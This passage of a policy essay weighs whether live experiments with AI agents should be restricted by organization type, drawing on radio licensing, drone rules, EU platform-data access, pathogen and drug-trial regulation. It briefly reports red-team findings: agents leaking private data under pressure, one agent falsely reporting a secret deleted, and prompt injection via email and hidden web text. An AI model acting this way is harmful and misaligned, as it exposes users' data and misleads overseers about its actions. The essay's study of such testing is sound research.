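A review board may also decide that an experiment on volunteers is not research on people. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota emailed deliberately flawed code to the maintainers of Linux, the free operating system, to see whether they would catch the flaws. The university's board concluded that this was not human research. The maintainers disagreed, and in 2021 a senior maintainer banned the university from contributing. The Common Rule defines a human subject as someone "about whom" a researcher obtains information,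 so the doctoral student could likewise argue that she is studying the agent rather than the maintainers.

In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, data governance scholar Linnet Taylor calls for wider review. She argues that technology companies constantly experiment on the public without the checks that medicine adopted after its own scandals. Her examples include tests of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, where people cannot easily refuse. She wants regulators to update their definition of an experiment, because people often do not know they are in one.

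The refugee camps are a strong example. But Taylor also describes the public release of generative AI as an experiment on society, and points to students who cheat with ChatGPT and lawyers whose filings cite invented cases. If every release with unpredictable effects is an experiment, ethics committees would have to approve most new software.

Wider review is at least legally possible. Since 2002, Maryland has required human research in the state to follow the federal rules, whoever pays for it. In 2014 two law professors argued that this covered Facebook's experiments. Facebook replied that lawmakers had not meant the rules to cover ordinary product development. Much would therefore depend on how the law defined research.

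People who want to relax review point to the same gap. A company can change its product for every user without asking anyone, but a university may need a committee's permission to test the same change on half of them for harm. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, uses the term "A/B illusion" for people's tendency to object to such a comparison even when they would accept either version on its own. Review also takes time, and it can push researchers to work inside companies, where the public may never see the results. It doesn't guarantee good behavior either, since an ethics committee had reviewed the Zurich experiment.

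The Zurich researchers were free to ignore the committee's advice, and they did. In a drug trial, the committee could have refused approval, and the researchers could not have started. The case suggests that review does little when the committee can only advise, which makes it weaker evidence against review in general.

The argument about product changes is better, but it applies mainly to harmless comparisons, not to inventing a trauma counselor to win a debate. It would make sense to relax review for universities when an experiment could at worst waste a few minutes of people's time, and to extend review to companies when an experiment deceives people or could seriously harm them. Companies would object to the delay, as universities already do.

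Even that would not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, because the plan for a supposedly closed test includes no human subjects for an ethics committee to consider. An engineer checking the network connections would have been more useful than a committee.

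## What happened where permission did depend on the type of organization?

Drug trial rules and select agent registration let almost any kind of organization apply. In three other systems, permission depended on the type of organization: an American licence for radio experiments, American rules on small drones before 2016, and the EU's rules on who may study the internal data of large online platforms. Each involves something the public shares. The radio rule is still in force after 13 years. In 2016, a single rule for nearly everyone replaced most of the drone system. The EU's scheme opened in October 2025 and had approved no researchers by mid-September 2026.

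### A faster route for radio laboratories

A badly designed transmitter can drown out a neighbor's phone or an ambulance's radio, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the American airwaves, licenses radio experiments, normally one project at a time. The FCC's *Radio Experimentation and Market Trials* (2013) created an alternative, the program experimental license, which covers all of an institution's experiments at one location for five years. The FCC wanted institutions to turn ideas into finished products faster.

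Under the current rules, in eCFR's *Experimental Radio Service*, five kinds of institution can apply:

- colleges and universities with an accredited graduate research program in engineering
- research laboratories
- hospitals and other health care institutions
- manufacturers of radio equipment
- manufacturers that build radio equipment into other products

An applicant on the list must also control the area where it will experiment and have a system for monitoring many research projects at once. It must show expertise in managing radio spectrum, or have a partner with that expertise. So the type of organization is a proxy for competence and supervision, but the FCC also checks for both separately.

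At least ten days before each experiment, the licensee must post a description on a public FCC website, including the frequencies, power, location and steps it will take to avoid interference. It must also name a "stop buzzer", a person who is available throughout the experiment and can end all transmissions immediately. If the experiment might affect mobile phones, emergency alerts or public safety radio, the licensee needs a plan to warn the other users, fix any harm quickly and keep vital services going by other means.

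After ten days the experiment can start without specific approval. Other licensed users of the airwaves can object in the meantime, and the FCC expects both parties to negotiate in good faith, but only the FCC can block the experiment. If the experiment causes harmful interference, the licensee must stop as soon as it finds out, and it can't resume until it has satisfied the FCC that the problem will not recur. The licensee must post the results, including any interference, within 30 days after the experiment ends.

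An inventor working alone does not qualify for this licence. He can still apply for a conventional experimental licence, which the FCC grants to individuals as well as organizations. It covers one project or a series of closely related ones, usually for two years. For an experiment lasting six months or less, he can request a special temporary authorization, normally at least ten days in advance. He needs no licence if he keeps his transmitter inside a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio waves. The type rule therefore doesn't bar anyone from experimenting, but it does determine how often they must ask for permission.

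The rule probably keeps out some competent people, such as an engineer with a good record and no institution. It may also keep out some good universities, because ABET, the accrediting body it relies on, mainly accredits bachelor's degrees. These mistakes do fairly little harm, because anyone wrongly excluded can still experiment under the conventional licence, though it takes longer. Eligible institutions also need that licence for riskier or more commercial work, including market trials and anything that requires an environmental assessment.

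Organizations that do not qualify for a licence can still run experiments by working with one that holds it. The licensee must ensure that only people it has authorized operate its transmitters, but the rules do not require those people to be its employees. A startup could therefore test its equipment on a university's campus under the university's licence, as long as the test was not a product trial. The university could not transfer the licence to the startup, and one named person at the university would remain responsible for all the experiments and have the authority to stop them.

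It is harder to judge whether institutions deserve their easier route, because their records are not comparable with those of conventional licensees. Institutions must report interference after every experiment, whereas conventional licensees report only if the FCC asks.

### Drones before 2016

Before August 2016, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could treat the same small drone differently depending on who was flying it and why.

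| Who wanted to fly | What they needed in early 2016 |
|---|---|
| A hobbyist, for fun | No permission, if the flight met safety conditions set by Congress |
| A state university, for its own aeronautical research | An FAA certificate, with the university vouching for its own drone and pilots |
| A state university, to teach students to fly | In practice, the same exemption as a company |
| A private university or a company | An FAA exemption, a certificate and a pilot with an aviation licence |

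The reason was legal rather than technical. American law distinguishes public aircraft, which governments operate, from civil aircraft, and it largely leaves governments to decide whether their own aircraft and pilots are fit to fly. A state university can count as part of the government. Everyone else had to meet civil standards written for aircraft with people on board, which hardly any small drone could do. A 2012 law let the FAA exempt low-risk drones from some of these standards and barred it from making new rules for model aircraft flown as a hobby. An FAA (2016) memorandum lists the three legal options then open to anyone not flying a model aircraft: public aircraft status, a drone with a certified design, or an exemption.

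The "public" category stood for a government's responsibility for its own operations, and the "hobby" category probably stood for flights that were harmless, or at least not worth a dispute with model aircraft clubs. Neither category was a good measure of whether a drone would hit somebody.

The definitions soon produced odd results. Public aircraft must generally serve a governmental function, and the FAA concluded in *Operation of UAS as Public Aircraft for Educational Purposes* (2014) that education was not one. A state university with a certificate for research therefore could not use it to teach students to fly, although a hobbyist could fly the same drone without asking the FAA. Crowell & Moring's *A Parting of the Clouds for Drones in Academia* reports that dozens of colleges with drone courses had to teach them without flying drones.

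The FAA sent cease-and-desist notices to universities that taught students to fly drones, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2016). In May 2016 the agency reversed its position and decided that students' flights could count as a hobby if nobody paid them. Faculty are paid to teach, so they could give only minimal help with the controls, which left most of the flying in class to students.

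Companies suffered most from the rule based on organization type. A farmer could fly a drone over his field for pleasure without permission, but he needed an exemption to check his crops with it. The FAA had approved 5,188 operators through such exemptions by May 9, 2016, according to AviationPros' *FAA Shifts Policy to Allow Drone Use for Educational Purposes*. Amazon took some of its drone delivery tests abroad.

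The rule also gave careless hobbyists too much freedom, and the exemption made this hard to correct. When the FAA required hobbyists to register their drones in December 2015, one of them sued. A federal court struck down the requirement in 2017 because Congress had barred new rules for model aircraft. Congress had to pass another law to restore registration. A government that exempts a whole type of operator may later struggle to impose even a minor requirement on it.

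Companies and private researchers could get around the rule by working with a state university that held a certificate. The FAA tried to limit this. Mondaq's *FAA Memorandum May Jeopardize Certain State University Research Projects Involving Unmanned Aircraft* describes the FAA's view that the research had to "belong" to the university, and warns that this could discourage outside funding. The FAA's concern was reasonable, because the certificate was based on a government's responsibility for its own flights, and a university that takes part in name only has little such responsibility. But ownership is hard to determine when a company pays for a project, a professor designs it and a student flies the drone.

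On August 29, 2016, new rules called Part 107 replaced most of this. A company, a university or an individual could now fly a drone weighing less than 55 pounds for work if the person in charge had passed a written test. The drone had to stay within height and distance limits, and it could not fly over people who were not taking part unless they were under cover. Part 107 combined a duty rule with an activity rule, and the ban on flying over bystanders protected them whoever was flying.

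Some of the rules still depend on the type of organization. Rupprecht Law's *Section 333 Exemption vs Part 107 vs Public COA* explains that governments can still use the public aircraft route. In 2018 Congress replaced the hobby exemption with a stricter one and let colleges use it for teaching and research. But almost everyone can now use another route, so it matters much less if the FAA puts someone in the wrong category.

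### Vetted researchers in the EU

Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to give "vetted researchers" unpublished data, such as which posts each user saw or the results of tests on new features. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as illegal content or interference in elections. These researchers only read data, so the danger to outsiders is that private information is leaked or misused.

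*Vetted researchers*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists the conditions for access to data. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure and confidential. They must also show that they need the data, use it only for the permitted kind of research, and publish their results free of charge.

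EU law defines a research organisation as a university, research institute or other body whose main goal is scientific research, or education that includes research. It must be a nonprofit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public interest mission that a member state recognizes. A company with decisive influence over it must not get preferential access to the results. A nonprofit that mainly does research can qualify even if it is not an academic institution. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller, describes the definition more narrowly, as covering only researchers at academic institutions.

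The test of organization type is a proxy for independence from the platforms and for an institution's ability to protect sensitive data. As with the radio licence, regulators also check these qualities directly. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) suggests that applicants could prove their affiliation with an employment contract, their independence with a signed declaration and their data security with a commitment letter from their institution.

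The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. That is usually Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 platforms covered in September 2025, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Researchers can apply through their own country's regulator, but it gives only an initial assessment.

A journalist at an ordinary newspaper or a freelance data analyst cannot become a vetted researcher, however good their work is, because neither belongs to a research organisation. They can still request data under Article 40(12), which covers only data that is already public. *Researchers' access to data*, from the Romanian regulator ANCOM, explains that this route does not require membership of a research organisation, but applicants must still meet the conditions on commercial independence, funding, security and need.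 A reporter at a nonprofit newsroom may well meet them, while one at a newspaper owned by shareholders could have trouble showing independence from commercial interests. Applicants must apply to the platform itself, which has an obvious incentive to be unhelpful. CELE's *Data Access for Researchers* describes the experience so far as poor, though the Commission has begun to enforce the duty to provide access and has fined X.

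*Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* notes that researchers anywhere can in principle qualify if they study risks in the EU. A professor in Brazil could therefore request internal data about a Belgian election, even though a reporter in Brussels could not.

CDT Europe (2024), a digital rights group, asked the Commission to exclude law enforcement agencies and anyone working for them, because the scheme could become a surveillance tool in some countries. A police research institute might appear to qualify as a research organisation, and the group doubted that every national regulator would be independent enough to refuse it.

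So far, though, the bigger problem has been getting any applicants approved. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their own application was refused. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer, from two Dutch universities, wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator turned them down the following February for failing five of the seven conditions. One of the five was proof that they were eligible researchers, which they failed despite working full time at universities because they had sent documents in a language the regulator does not accept.

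The regulator also found too little detail on their commercial independence, data security, reasons for needing the data and plans for publishing results. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and defend strict safeguards for such sensitive data. But they conclude that the institution is in effect the applicant, even though the application names a researcher, and that future applicants should involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the beginning. An academic at a small college without such staff could meet the requirement on organization type and still have little chance of approval.

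Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), which does not give the number of refusals. Brandstätter reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that nobody had obtained data by that date. In June, the law firm Matheson mentioned one refusal, presumably the Dutch team's, in a piece on Mondaq. Bruns reported in mid-September that regulators had still not approved any applications.

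Affiliation is probably not the main reason for this. In Coimisiún na Meán's survey of likely applicants, 82% were at universities, 12% were at non-governmental organizations, and the other 6% were independent or worked for private or government bodies. Most applicants therefore pass the test of organization type and are held up by the other conditions or the queue. If so, abolishing that test would do little to speed up the process and would probably lengthen the queue.

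Partnership is harder here than in radio. Every researcher named in the application must prove an affiliation, so a journalist can't simply join a professor's team. But the Commission's regulation accepts "any other form of legal association" as well as employment, which means a visiting fellowship might be enough. Universities therefore have a lot of power over which outsiders take part.

It is too early to know whether the test will last. The Commission began evaluating the whole Act in December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

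### What carries over to AI agents

The radio rule and the EU rule both favor universities, but they treat companies in opposite ways. A manufacturer can get a program radio licence because it understands transmitters, but it could not become a vetted researcher because it has a commercial interest. A government that wanted to limit live experiments to trustworthy organizations would have to decide what it trusted them to do. A rule based on organization type and meant to select for technical skill and round-the-clock monitoring would admit OpenAI and exclude many nonprofits. If the government cared more about independence, it would exclude Anthropic and Andon Labs, which ran the best-known experiments and published many of the faults they found.

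The radio licence is the most promising model because it gives some types of organization a faster route to permission without barring the others. An AI company or a university with good monitoring could get a general permit and post each experiment ten days ahead. A hobbyist would apply for one experiment at a time. If the regulator misjudged a type of organization, a careful hobbyist would face extra paperwork or a careless company would get less scrutiny. The second mistake is more serious, given what happened in 2026, so the regulator would need the FCC's power to stop any experiment immediately.

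But the fast route might cover few of the experiments that matter. The FCC limits it to places the applicant controls, and the closest equivalent for an agent is a company's own office and internal network. Anthropic's first office shop would qualify, but the Stockholm café and any experiment on the open web would not. Andon Market would also need the ordinary licence, since it is at least partly a market trial.

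Advance notice also works better for radio experiments than for experiments with AI agents. The people whose signals might suffer hold licences, so the FCC knows who they are, and they have engineers who can read a notice and object. Volunteers who maintain free software projects don't check a government website for notices of agent experiments. The operators of large sites such as GitHub and Reddit could check on their behalf, but the operators' interests don't always match their users'. Advance notice can also spoil an experiment on people, which isn't a problem when the experiment is on radio signals.

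The exemption for Faraday cages works because engineers can measure whether radio waves escape from the enclosure. After the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, regulators should ask for proof that an AI test is sealed before giving it the same exemption.

The drone rules suggest that if permission depended entirely on the type of organization or the purpose of the experiment, officials would have to decide whose experiment each one was, as the FAA did with research that had to "belong" to a university. An engineer at an AI company might run an agent at home on a Sunday, partly for fun and partly to learn something useful for work. A student might use a university account, a grant from a startup and a personal laptop. Deciding whose experiment it was would do little to help officials judge what the agent might do to a stranger. The number of applications could also grow quickly, because an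 agent is even easier to obtain than a drone. When the FAA switched to a common rule, it already knew a good deal about the dangers of flying objects and could set simple limits on weight and height, but no one has comparable limits for agents yet.

If only certain types of organization could run live experiments with agents, others would also look for eligible partners. That could be useful if a university properly supervised an outsider's experiment, but a partner could also charge for the use of its name and do little supervision. To prevent that, a regulator could require the partner to name one person with the power to stop the experiment, as the FCC does. That person would need control of the agent's accounts and passwords to be able to stop it without asking the outside organization.

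## What would a restriction cost open research?

No government has restricted live experiments with AI agents by type of organization, so nobody has measured what that would do to research. The closest evidence comes from American work on dangerous pathogens and European drug trials, both of which came under stricter rules in the 2000s. Universities and companies could both still apply, but many universities found the new requirements harder to afford.

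### Anthrax papers per million dollars

Two American laws passed in 2001 and 2002 created most of today's system of select agent registration. Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University looked for the laws' effects in the scientific literature. According to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010), they examined who wrote papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, which institutions worked together and how much American research money went into the work. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the rules do not cover.

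Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives the average number of papers per million dollars. The last column below follows from his figures.

| Subject | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Papers became more expensive even for the unregulated bacterium, so the rules can't explain the whole rise. If the same background trend affected all three subjects, dividing it out leaves an increase of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

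Even these adjusted figures may be too high. Funding for this research grew enormously after the anthrax letters of 2001, and some of it probably paid for expensive work that yields few papers, such as testing vaccines on monkeys. Morse points out that the study did not account for the kind of research, the price of laboratory animals or the cost of high-containment laboratories. He is not a neutral critic, since he worked at the CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the first version of the rules. But his objections are sound, and he notes that Dias and her colleagues recognized that their data were soft.

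Several effects that critics had feared did not appear. The number of papers rose, new scientists entered the field, more institutions worked together, and research did not become concentrated in a few gatekeeper laboratories. But many of the newcomers soon left, and work with foreign partners declined in part of anthrax research, though not in Ebola research. During this time, the government was spending heavily on the field. A restriction on AI agent experiments would probably not come with similar funding, so the results might be worse.

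A study of published papers also can't count the projects that nobody started. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) asked people in the affected laboratories what they had given up. Many universities and public health laboratories had closed their select agent programs, largely because security equipment was expensive to buy and maintain. Checking one person's suitability to handle the most dangerous pathogens could cost over $2,000. Some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners rather than pay them for months while they waited for clearance. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, an Army virologist told Grant that she got into her containment laboratory after about a month in 1998, but that newcomers needed six to nine months at the time of the interview.

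These examples come from interviews, and Berger and colleagues don't estimate how common such losses were. The affected researchers generally didn't want the rules abolished. In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of the investigators who responded thought the government should regulate these pathogens.

### European drug trials after 2004

The EU's 2001 Clinical Trials Directive was meant to simplify the rules for drug trials and make them more alike across member states, which had until May 2004 to apply it. In Germany, for example, sponsors had previously only notified the authorities of a trial, but under the directive they needed authorization.

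Eight years later the European Commission proposed to replace the Directive. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2012)369* (2012) reports that the average delay before a trial could start had risen by 90%, to 152 days, and administrative costs for non-commercial sponsors by 98%. Insurance fees for companies had risen by 800%, although the Commission found no evidence of more or larger claims for injury. The memorandum also reports that trial applications fell by 25% between 2007 and 2011.

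That last figure, the 25% fall, is the weakest because the Commission measured it from a peak. *Impact assessment of the European Clinical Trials Directive* (Hartmann, 2012) reports that applications across the EU rose from 3,969 in 2005 to 5,028 in 2007 before they began to fall. A 25% fall from 5,028 leaves about 3,770, which is only 5% below the 2005 figure. The Commission had no comparable count from before the Directive. It conceded that other causes had contributed to the fall, and Prescrire (2013), a French drug bulletin, objected that it should have taken worldwide trends into account.

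The evidence of harm to academic research is stronger. Hartmann compared applications in six large countries before and after they adopted the Directive. In the UK, applications from non-commercial sponsors, such as universities, fell 57%, from an average of 592 a year to 256, while companies' applications fell only 12%. *Clinical research in Finland in 2002 and 2007* reports a similar fall in Finnish trials without a commercial sponsor, from about 90 in 2002 to 40 in 2010.

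But in Italy non-commercial applications rose from 153 a year to 260 under the same Directive. Italy had exempted academic sponsors from fees, helped with the cost of the drugs and taxed drug companies' promotional budgets to pay for independent research. The UK had made its own changes to ethics committees and hospital approvals, which also slowed trials and probably caused part of the British decline.

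Studies also disagree because they count trials differently. ICREL, an EU-wide study, counted a trial once for each country where its sponsor applied, so a few large multinational trials could mask a large fall in the number of small ones. It found that commercial applications rose by 10.5% between 2003 and 2007, while non-commercial applications fell by 25.6%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

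Berdel, Dreyling and colleagues (2026) give a more dramatic example in *Academic treatment optimization studies in oncology and internal medicine*. The German society for childhood cancer had 33 open trials testing better ways to use treatments in 2002, and only two in 2017. Its drug trials under the Directive rose from none to 16 over the same period, so its total number of trials fell by nearly half. Its registries, which record how patients do under ordinary care, rose from one to 28. Registries face fewer rules, but they are much worse than randomized trials at showing which of two treatments works better. Berdel and colleagues accept that the timing does not prove that the Directive caused these changes.

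AI researchers might respond to a restriction by studying simulations and published logs instead of running live experiments. The number of papers about agents could then keep rising while researchers learned less about how agents treat strangers.

The 2014 Regulation, which has covered all EU drug trials since January 2025, fixed some of these problems. Sponsors now apply through one portal, countries assess multinational trials together, and trials that add little risk beyond that of normal treatment face lighter requirements. But the change was also disruptive. *A decade of clinical trials in Italy (2016–2025)* shows Italian applications dropping to 688 in 2023, when the new portal became compulsory, and recovering to 838 by 2025. Academics also still struggle to run trials across borders. *Experiences with low-intervention clinical trials* reports that in March 2024 only 9% of authorized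 non-commercial trials ran in more than one country, compared with 75% of commercial ones, though lack of money probably explains some of the gap.

### What outsiders have found in AI agents

How much AI research would lose under a restriction depends on what people outside the AI companies contribute. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own rented computers, memory and access to the chat service Discord, and helped them set up email accounts. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a model to tools like these. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail.

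The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. One researcher told an agent a secret by email and then pressed it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its own email setup, with her approval, and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still on the mail provider's server. Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number but disclosed it when the same person asked for the whole email containing it. A third request, falsely presented as urgent, produced a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the man who asked.

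Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures and did not try to estimate how often they happen. The software was new and full of bugs, and people had prompted most of the agents' actions. Still, these failures would be hard to find by testing a model alone, because they arose when the agent had a memory, an inbox and several people giving it instructions. The Journal's reporters had exposed Claudius's weaknesses in much the same way.

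Security firms have also found serious faults in agents that were already on sale. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's data without anyone clicking on anything. In August the browser company Brave showed that hidden text on a web page could make Comet, a rival's AI browser, reveal its user's login code. Testers can usually do this work on their own accounts, without involving bystanders. A restriction limited to live experiments would therefore leave much of it unaffected, but a careless definition of "live experiment" could include it.

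*Agents of Chaos* is a borderline case. The agents ran on isolated machines, but one of them posted about the deleted email on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and another agent there added the first to a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. People with no connection to the laboratory also gave the agents instructions. A strict regulator might well decide that the study needed a permit.

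Researchers at Northeastern University led the project, so it would pass most rules that favor universities. But eight of the paper's 38 authors were independent researchers, including Aditya Ratan Jannali, who found one of the worst failures when he got the list of 124 emails. A rule that covered everyone taking part would have excluded him.

### Legal protection for testers

Outside testers already need a kind of permission, because AI companies' terms of service forbid much of what a tester has to do. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that these terms deter honest safety research. A company that sees somebody trying to make its model misbehave may suspend the account without asking why, and the researcher may fear a lawsuit. A company's access programme for researchers helps only those the company selects.

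"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that companies make two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue over good-faith research that followed its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not close the researcher's account, or would at least allow an independent review of the decision. The paper also suggests that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance. Companies would then no longer choose which researchers to protect, but the arrangement would favor people with an institutional affiliation.

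In 2025 much the same group published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which addressed what happens after a tester finds a flaw. It proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company programs that accept reports about more than conventional security bugs, and a shared center to pass reports on. The center would help because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others, and a tester may not know whom to tell.

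Protection for outside testers has improved unevenly since then. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to support exempting AI testers from the law against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the testers' main difficulty was that companies control access to their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers among a developer's employees, but not outside testers.

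A safe harbor would not be enough for live experiments, though. OpenAI can promise not to sue a researcher whose agent bothers a bakery, but the bakery could still sue. And if a type rule barred the researcher, OpenAI's promise would not make the experiment legal. A safe harbor is meant to bring in testers whom the companies did not choose, but a type rule would turn some of them away.

### Would licences protect large firms?

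The best-known argument against licensing AI is that it would protect the companies it was meant to control. In 2023 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a licensing requirement for building powerful models would become unenforceable as training got cheaper, and would concentrate the market in a few firms until then. If everybody then relied on the same few models, one flaw could cause failures everywhere. Neel Guha and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, similarly warned that licensing could keep out smaller developers and let large ones shape the rules. They saw more value in registration as a way for governments to learn about risks, but thought it would be hard to define which systems had to register.

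Supporters of licensing wanted a narrower policy than their critics sometimes implied. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that licensing is "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities" and could be excessive for the models of the time. Frontier models also cost so much to train that few small firms could build one even if no licence were required.

This reply is reasonable for building models, but it does not apply to experiments. A student can run an agent for a few hundred dollars, so a restriction would shut out small operators. A licence for live experiments would therefore be more likely than the one Anderljung and colleagues discussed to favor large organizations.

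The evidence from other fields is mixed. Companies coped better than universities with the Clinical Trials Directive, which supports the critics. But American pathogen research became less centralized after registration, and at least one large drug company closed its select agent laboratories because of the cost.

The large AI firms have not been consistent either. *Certified Safe* (2024) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, supporting licensing before the Senate. Critics suspected that Altman wanted to keep competitors out. But in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be disastrous. Perhaps he had decided that licensing would burden OpenAI more than its rivals, or perhaps only the politics had changed.

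The scholars have changed their positions less. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor still oppose limiting who may have powerful AI and argue for making society more resilient to misuse. Two of Guha's co-authors, Rishi Bommasani and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, worked on a 2025 report for California's governor that favored transparency, incident reporting and legal protection for outside testers. Anderljung co-wrote *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which recommends that regulators begin with broad principles and close supervision and write detailed rules as they learn more. Both sides now place more emphasis on giving governments better information, though they still disagree about whether governments should be able to refuse permission.

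### Waivers, hosts and shared test sites

Restricting live experiments could prevent some research, delay other research, and leave some questions that only permitted organizations could check. Governments often try to soften such rules with fee waivers, host institutions or shared facilities, but each solves only part of the problem.

Fee waivers are meant to enable research that would otherwise not be attempted. Suppose that the fee, insurance and paperwork for an experiment come to $5,000. That would add 1% to the costs of a company spending $500,000, but it would raise a student's costs from $500 to $5,500. Waiving the fee helps her only if it is a large part of the $5,000. Italy's experience suggests that insurance can matter more. After a 2009 decree set minimum insurance for drug trials, many institutions limited the trials their staff could start, and non-commercial trials fell for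 the first time in eight years even though fee waivers were in place. Requiring insurance so that operators can compensate bystanders may therefore stop the student from running her experiment.

A fee waiver would not reduce delays and could lengthen them, because more people would apply and the regulator would have less income to pay reviewers. Even a wait of 152 days, the average for European drug trials in 2012, could be too long for agent research. OpenClaw changed so fast that Shapira and colleagues had to upgrade it during their two-week study.

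Host institutions can let people do research they would not qualify to do alone, as Northeastern's laboratory in effect did for the independent researchers. But this was easy because the laboratory had no licence to lose. Berger and colleagues found that several institutions had cut back or ended visiting scientist schemes for select agent work because clearing each visitor took too much time and money. Most hosts required visitors to go through the host's own program even when they already had clearance at home. A university liable for an outsider's AI agent would probably be just as cautious, and its checks would add to the delay.

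Shared test sites are the most promising way to reduce delay. Small drug companies that want to test a treatment against anthrax usually pay a contract laboratory that already has the registration, guards and trained staff. The equivalent for agents might be a group of shops, forums and software projects that agree to take part, with staff who could stop any agent at once. A researcher would book time there instead of seeking a new permit. The price would matter, because contract laboratories pass their costs on to clients. In pathogen research the government often funds the client, but an independent researcher testing agents would need a subsidy.

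But everyone at such a site would know that agents might be present. Researchers could use it to test whether an agent wrecks its own inbox or gives away a customer's data, but it would be much less useful for learning whether an unsuspecting volunteer notices a malicious code change. Experiments on unsuspecting people would still need individual permission, and they are the ones a regulator would have the most reason to refuse.

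None of these remedies guarantees that outsiders can check what insiders say. A waiver does not give outsiders access to a company's records, and a host university or test site can examine an unreleased model, or one without its filters, only if the developer agrees. The outside review of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI giving the reviewers access. Outsiders could insist on access only if the law gave them a right to it, as EU law does for vetted researchers who want platform data. Even then, they might wait a long time for approval.

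## Would experiments move abroad, and would that reduce the risk?

Some researchers and companies that could not get permission at home would probably run their experiments abroad. Companies have moved tests of self-driving cars, delivery drones and new drugs, partly to avoid slow or strict rules, but few American stem cell scientists moved, despite wide predictions of an exodus. Relocation would be a bigger problem with AI agents, because an agent running in one country can reach people in another. A government could therefore lose the research while much of the risk remained.

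### Uber's cars in Arizona

In December 2016, Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. The state revoked the registration of 16 cars because Uber refused to apply for the permit (Etehad, *Uber moves its self-driving cars to Arizona after California revokes registration*, 2016). Trucks took the cars away the next day (The Register, *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona*, 2016). Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no such permit and whose governor publicly welcomed the company.

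The timing leaves little doubt that California's permit requirement caused Uber's move, but the state had not banned the tests. Its officials offered to help Uber get a permit quickly, and 20 companies, including Google and Tesla, were already following the rules. Uber got a California permit in March 2017, so the requirement drove out one company for a few months. But that company had refused supervision that the others accepted, so operators who move may be less careful than those who stay.

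On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian. The operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been looking at her phone.

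The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one the previous autumn. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's.

The NTSB also blamed Arizona's transportation department for insufficient oversight. When Uber arrived, the state required little more than someone who could direct the car if necessary. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the governor had created a committee to oversee self-driving cars, but it met only twice.

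California's permit might not have saved the woman's life. The state's rules at the time dealt mainly with driver training, insurance and reporting, and did not require a second person in the car. But the crash shows that a company can move a dangerous test to a place where officials barely watch it.

### Amazon's drones in Canada and Britain

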